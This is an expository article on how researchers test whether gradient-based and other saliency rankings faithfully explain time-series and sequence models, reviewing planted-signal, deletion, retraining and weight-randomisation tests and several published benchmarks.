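Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on changed inputs, which is also the usual way to check a ranking from another method. Researchers call a ranking faithful if it matches how the model uses its inputs. An unfaithful ranking can still look sensible to an expert, for instance if it gives a low rank to a faulty sensor that a demand model depends on but no engineer would expect to matter.

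A correctly computed gradient describes, by definition, how the output responds to very small changes in the input, and finite differences can confirm the computation. Most tests instead check whether the top-ranked inputs account for the prediction or contain the information that makes it accurate. A gradient ranking can therefore fail such a test even when every derivative is right.

### What each test can show

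The most direct test uses artificial data. Researchers hide a signal in cells of their choice, fill the rest with noise, train a model and check whether the ranking puts the chosen cells first. They usually report precision, the share of top-ranked cells that contain signal, and recall, the share of signal cells that the ranking finds. But the model may not use the whole signal. If a signal lasts 30 steps and any five are enough to recognise it, the model may use only five, and a perfectly faithful ranking would then have a recall of 17 per cent. The LSTM in the 2019 box experiments that hardly learned to use the early box is an extreme case.

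A deletion test does not require knowing in advance which inputs matter, so it also works on real data. Researchers replace the top-ranked inputs with zeros, averages or noise, run the trained model again and measure how far its output or accuracy falls. They compare this drop with the drop from deleting random inputs. One weakness is that deletion creates inputs unlike the training data, so the drop may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the lost information.

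Deletion tests also inherently favour measures of contribution. In a linear model, setting an input to zero changes the output by exactly the gradient times the input, so a correct ranking by plain gradients can fail the test.

Hooker and colleagues proposed a retraining test in 2019 to deal with unfamiliar inputs. They replaced the top-ranked inputs in both the training and test data, then trained a new model on the altered data so that it would have seen the replacement values before. However, the new model can switch to correlated inputs, such as the 2 p.m. temperature instead of the 3 p.m. one, so a correct ranking may appear to fail. The test is also slow because every ranking method and every share of replaced inputs needs its own training run.

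In the weight-randomisation test, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018, researchers replace the trained weights with random ones and compute the ranking again. A ranking that barely changes can't depend on what the model learned. A ranking that does change isn't necessarily correct, since a wrong ranking can change too. A correct gradient ranking may also stay partly the same, because an untrained network can have sensitivities similar to those of the trained one, as Qwen2-0.5B did with its U-shaped lag profile.

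### Deleted words and toy arithmetic

In 2017, Arras and colleagues ran a deletion test on the LSTM that rated film reviews. The model read each sentence in both directions and chose among five grades, from very negative to very positive, with an accuracy of 46.3 per cent. The team deleted up to five words from each of the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words by setting the words' vectors to zero. In correctly classified sentences, they deleted the highest-ranked words first, which should make accuracy fall. In misclassified sentences, they started with the lowest-ranked words, because removing words that count against the true class should make accuracy rise.

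LRP had a larger effect than squared gradients in both cases, and on the misclassified sentences squared gradients did worse than random deletion. A square can't be negative, so the lowest-ranked words were those with almost no influence, such as "of" and "that", rather than the words that had misled the network. Over the whole test set, squared gradients also ranked "broken-down" first and "lackadaisical" fourth for the class "very positive", while LRP ranked "funnier" and "charm" highest. The score for "very positive" may well be sensitive to changes in "lackadaisical" without the word being evidence for the class.

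In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) gave LSTMs a task with a known answer. Each time step had two channels. At two random steps, the first channel contained a number and the second a zero. At all other steps, the first contained a zero and the second a number. The LSTMs had to add the two numbers in the first channel or, in a second version, subtract the later one from the earlier one. The team trained 50 LSTMs with a single hidden unit on each version, using sequences of 4 to 10 steps, and tested them on sequences of 13 or 14. All of them solved the task with a mean squared error below 0.0001.

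An ideal contribution score gives each of the two numbers its own value, with a minus sign for the one the network subtracts, and gives zero to the other steps. The table includes contextual decomposition, which splits an LSTM's state into the part due to a chosen input and the rest. The LRP version in the table gives all the relevance of a gated product to the content.

| Method | Addition: share of score on the two numbers | Subtraction: share of score on the two numbers | Subtraction: correlation with first and second number |
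|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 99.7% | 98.3% | 0.98, −0.99 |
| LRP | 99.95% | 99.3% | 0.99, −0.99 |
| Occlusion | 99.8% | 25.4% | 0.99, −0.69 |
| Contextual decomposition | 99.9% | 49.4% | −0.26, −0.50 |

Occlusion failed on subtraction. Arras and colleagues suspect this was because it deleted one of the two numbers to subtract, and the network had only been trained on sequences containing both. Occlusion may have avoided this problem on addition because the network doesn't need to store which number came first.

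The team left plain gradients out of the table because they performed poorly, which was to be expected. A model that adds up the first channel has a sensitivity of 1 to that channel at every step, including the steps where it contains a zero, so in a sequence of 14 steps the two numbers would get only 14 per cent of the total score. Those gradients are correct, because a small number in any of the empty cells would change the sum. But the task measures contribution, which is why multiplying by the input fixes the problem.

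The 2019 paper also repeats the word-deletion test, deleting up to three words per sentence. It scales the results so that random deletion is at 0 and occlusion, measured by the change in the class probability, is at 100.

| Sentences | Squared gradient | Gradient times input | Contextual decomposition | LRP | Occlusion, measured by the raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 35 | 66 | 92 | 97 | 96 |
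| Misclassified | −18 | 31 | 36 | 49 | 50 |

Occlusion has an advantage in this test because it computes its scores in nearly the same way as the test does, by removing words and measuring how the output changes. LRP almost matched it on the correctly classified sentences with one forward and one backward pass. But LRP's result depended heavily on its rule for gates. Three other versions, which divide the relevance between gate and content, scored between −3 and 15. One of them splits it equally, as *MambaLRP* and *AttnLRP* later did for products in other architectures. So a rule that works for one family of models may need to be tested again on another.

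### The 2020 benchmark

After the box experiments, Ismail and colleagues extended the planted-signal test to more networks and saliency methods in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020). They measured precision and recall and found that the combinations of network and method generally could not reliably identify which inputs mattered at which time. They attribute this mainly to a confusion between time and variables. For instance, a map may have high scores at the right hour, but for temperature, humidity and load alike when only one of them carried the signal.

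Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, scores the time steps first and the variables second. It can use any saliency method as its base:

1. Compute the saliency map for the original input.
2. Mask all variables at one time step, compute the map again and add up the absolute changes over the whole map. The total is the importance of that step. Repeat this for every step.
3. At each step whose importance exceeds a threshold, mask one variable at a time and measure the change in the map in the same way. The total is the importance of that variable at that step.
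4. Multiply the two numbers to get the score of each input cell.

Ismail and colleagues report that this improves the maps substantially, but it takes more computation. With plain gradients as the base, the demand example needs one backward pass for the original map, 24 for the time steps and up to 72 for the individual cells.

The rescaled score measures how much the saliency map changes when a reading is masked, and no longer measures sensitivity. In a linear model the gradients don't depend on the input values, so with plain gradients as the base every rescaled score would be zero, even for an input with a huge coefficient. Gradient times input avoids this, because masking a reading removes at least that reading's own contribution from the map.

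Löffler (2022) also compared saliency methods for time series and found none that consistently beat the others on all metrics.

### Patterns that no single time step contains

Planted-signal tests usually assume that the signal occupies particular cells. A classifier of machine vibrations may instead depend on their frequency, which is a property of the whole series. Rezaei and Liu (2024) point out in *Explanation Space* that a dominant frequency is often hard to see in a map over time.

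*What about the Latent Space?* (2023), a study in the journal Machine Learning and Knowledge Extraction, tests such patterns directly on ten artificial datasets. In four of them, the class depended on a pattern that took up a fifth of the series, at the beginning, in the middle, at the end or at a random position. In the other six, each series consisted of one or ten sine waves plus noise, and the class depended on their frequency, phase or amplitude.

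They trained six networks: an ordinary LSTM, one with input-cell attention, two types of convolutional network, and versions of the LSTM and one of the convolutional networks with saliency-guided training. They then applied integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME and KernelSHAP, but not plain gradients, and examined the weights of the input-cell attention.

The maps were hard to interpret when the class depended on a property of the waves. Poor training can't explain this for frequency, because all six networks classified those series with 91 to 97 per cent accuracy. It could explain it for phase in the two LSTMs without attention, whose accuracy was 52 and 54 per cent. That is close to guessing, so they had no successful strategy for a map to show. The other four networks reached at least 95 per cent on phase.

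A short calculation shows what happens to plain gradients in such a case. Suppose a model's output is the strength of one frequency $\omega$ in a series of $N$ readings:

$$y = \Big|\sum_{t} x_t\, e^{-i\omega t}\Big|^2.$$

If the series is a pure wave of that frequency over a whole number of cycles, the derivative with respect to each reading is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t} = N x_t.$$

The gradient has the same shape as the series, so ranking the inputs by gradient size puts the peaks and troughs of every cycle first and the zero crossings last. Someone who reads the top of the list would conclude that the model responds to extreme values.

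A Fourier transform of the gradient still ranks the frequencies correctly, without another backward pass. If we write the input as a sum of waves, the chain rule gives the derivative with respect to the coefficient of $\cos(\omega_k t)$ as $\sum_t s_t \cos(\omega_k t)$, and similarly for the sine. In this example both sums are zero at every frequency except $\omega$. This method only works if the analyst already suspects that frequency matters.

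An earlier workshop paper by Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi, *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series*, suggests that redesigned versions of integrated gradients and DeepLIFT might detect such patterns. The later study recommends looking at counterfactual examples if the maps make no sense. These are similar series that the model assigns to another class, and plotting one with the original series can show a difference in phase or amplitude. If engineers already know that frequency matters, they can compute the frequencies first, train the model on them and rank them instead.

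### Results that depend on the predicted class

Researchers usually average a test score over a whole dataset, which can hide large differences between classes. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025), Baer, Grau and colleagues added a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend at a random position in each series of 150 noisy readings. In four datasets, this pattern was twice as strong in one class as in the other. In four more, it was twice as long, at 60 time steps instead of 30. They trained two convolutional networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, on 1,000 series from each dataset and ranked the time steps of 300 others by gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion.

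They scored every ranking in two ways. The location score measures how well the top-ranked steps match the planted pattern. It is the area under the precision-recall curve, rescaled so that a random ranking gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. The deletion score compares two orders of deletion:

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(p_i^{\text{lowest first}} - p_i^{\text{highest first}}\big),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the class after the replacement of $i$ steps with zeros or noise. A positive score means that deleting the highest-ranked steps did more damage.

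The following averages, calculated from the published results, combine both networks, both classes and both kinds of contrast.

| Pattern | Gradients: location score | Integrated gradients: location score | Occlusion: location score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level shift | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Pulse | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Sine wave | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Trend | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| All | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

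Plain gradients came first overall because of their lead on ResNet, although they were last for sine waves. On InceptionTime they tied with integrated gradients at 0.37. None of the scores is high, but this may partly reflect how the rankings were scored rather than errors in them. Baer and colleagues suggest that the rankings for level shifts concentrate on the points where the level changes. A network can recognise a shift from its edges, and if it does, a ranking that highlights only the edges is faithful but still gets a low location score.

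Which class had the better rankings depended on the score used. The location score was higher for the class with the stronger or longer pattern in seven of the eight datasets, while the deletion score was higher for the other class in six. The rank correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29 across datasets and classes. The deletion score, normally the only one available with real data, therefore gave very little information about whether the rankings found the pattern.

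The choice of which steps count as correct may contribute to the differences between classes. When two classes contain the same sine wave and differ only in its length, the evidence for the shorter one is that the wave stops after 30 steps. That evidence appears only in the steps after the wave, which the location score counts as noise.

Deletion tests are also biased, because a two-class classifier must assign even a blanked-out series to one of the classes. Deleting inputs pushes samples of the other class towards the wrong answer, but may never do so for samples of the class assigned to the blank series, however good their ranking is. Averaging over the classes hides this bias. Reporting a separate score for each class shows it but doesn't remove it.

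### Two ways of removing an input

The choice of replacement values can matter even more than the class. In *GRAIL*, Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain time-series classifiers by region, such as the QRS complex (the sharp spike in a heartbeat). Their method computes a version of Shapley values and replaces each removed region with a realistic generated alternative. They compared it with twelve other methods on six datasets, using InceptionTime throughout.

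Their faithfulness score is the rank correlation between the importance of each part of the input and the change in the model's output when they removed that part. They computed it twice, once with realistic replacements from their generator and once with simpler replacements that need not look like real data.

| Method | Artificial series: realistic | Artificial series: simple | Heartbeats: realistic | Heartbeats: simple |
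|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 0.87 | −0.18 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.29 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Gradient times input | −0.29 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| KernelSHAP | −0.23 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.48 |

On the artificial series, changing the replacement moves GRAIL from first to last of the thirteen methods, and integrated gradients from a negative correlation to the highest. Menadjiev and colleagues warn of "teaching to the test", in which a method does well because the test removes inputs the same way the method does. They raise this concern about rival methods' success with simple replacements, but it applies equally to GRAIL's success with realistic ones.

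They also write that GRAIL still scores best on real data when inputs are removed the way rival methods do it, with simple replacements. But in their own figures for the heartbeat data, eight of the twelve other methods scored higher than GRAIL under this kind of removal. The generator was also poorly calibrated on the datasets where GRAIL scored best, so its replacements may not be as realistic as described.

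The comparison doesn't include plain gradients. Integrated gradients beat gradient times input, the only other gradient-based method, in ten of the twelve combinations of dataset and replacement. This result looks more trustworthy than GRAIL's lead, since neither method removes regions to compute its scores.

Most of these benchmarks use classifiers. For forecasting, Delibasoglu and Heintz (2025), in *Learning Temporal Saliency for Time Series Forecasting with Cross-Scale Attention*, built eight artificial datasets in which the important variables and lags are known. In one, the important lags are 71 to 77, so a method that favours recent readings would miss them. They trained several forecasting networks and looked for the important variables with integrated gradients and by removing one variable at a time. Their own network, CrossScaleNet, gave the best results with removal, while the transformer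 iTransformer did better with integrated gradients, so a benchmark with only one of these networks could have favoured either method. This benchmark also omits plain gradients.

### Gradients and occlusion on aircraft faults

*LiteInception* (April 2026) compared plain gradients with other methods on real recordings, for which the correct ranking is unknown. Its network identifies 19 types of fault in light aircraft from 15 sensors and 2,048 time steps per flight. For each fault, the study took 30 correctly classified flights and averaged the scores from gradients, occlusion, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, which weights the last layer's internal features by their gradients.

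For faults of the oil cooler, all four methods placed the same three sensors among their top five. Four random selections of five sensors out of 15 would have only about 0.2 sensors in common on average. But for two other faults, no sensor made the top five of all four methods.

They agreed less about time. The table gives the part of the flight that contained the highest scores for five of the faults.

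| Fault | Gradients | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| Cracked cylinder | 41–90% | 12–22% |
| Cylinder compression | 30–90% | 0–9% |
| Propeller overspeed or damage | 20–89% | 0–12% |
| Cracked baffle | 23–90% | 78–87% |
| Engine failure | 29–86% | 62–84% |

For the first three faults, the two methods point to separate parts of the flight. The researchers think the early segments identified by occlusion might be used for early warnings. The gradients don't support this, and the study has no independent evidence of when the faults became visible.

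The gradient ranges also barely differ between faults. For all ten faults in the published comparison, they end between 85 and 91 per cent of the way through the flight. The researchers used the top tenth of the scores to set these limits, so a range that covers 60 per cent of the flight means that the highest gradients were widely scattered. The ranges for a damaged propeller and a leaking gasket are almost the same, so they probably depend more on the flights or the network than on either fault.

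The researchers also added noise to the data from one flight per fault. In their main example, an intake gasket leak, the network's confidence fell from 0.85 to 0.34 and the maps from all four methods became diffuse. They take this as confirmation that the maps had shown what the network based its decision on, but the evidence is weak because any method that responds to the input can produce a different map when noise is added. The gradient map changed the most, even with mild noise. The method may be defective, or the map may accurately reflect a network whose gradients change quickly with the input.

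The study also includes a kind of retraining test. Before building their final network, the researchers reduced the inputs from 23 sensors to 15 and retrained a larger network, whose accuracy rose from 69.7 to 77.6 per cent. They chose the sensors by combining loss gradients with two other scores and their own knowledge of engines. The two fuel gauges ranked low by gradient but high by a measure of statistical dependence on the fault, perhaps because some faults are associated with longer flights. Removing the eight sensors clearly helped, but the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from using the gradients. The researchers could have measured this by also retraining the network with 15 sensors chosen by gradients alone and with 15 chosen at random.

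### Where plain gradients win and lose

Plain gradients succeeded most clearly in the location test of Baer and colleagues, which used convolutional networks. These networks have short paths from every time step to the output, so early inputs don't fade as they can in an LSTM. In the 2021 tests of saliency-guided training, by contrast, gradient rankings for an LSTM had lower precision than random ones. Gradients also did well in the test with a delayed label, where FIT and occlusion failed, since a derivative can reflect an effect that takes several steps to appear. They did worse than methods that measure contribution on word deletion and toy arithmetic, as the mathematics of those tests would suggest.

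The tests don't agree well enough to produce one overall order of methods. Averaging their scores wouldn't help, because a ranking can order the inputs correctly by sensitivity but incorrectly by contribution. It makes more sense to test a ranking on the task it will be used for. If the grid operator wants to know which sensor errors would distort the forecast most, the operator can add realistic errors to temperature, humidity and load in turn and compare the resulting changes with the gradient ranking. The errors should last as long as real ones do. With 1,000 past forecasts and three variables, one round takes 3,000 model runs.
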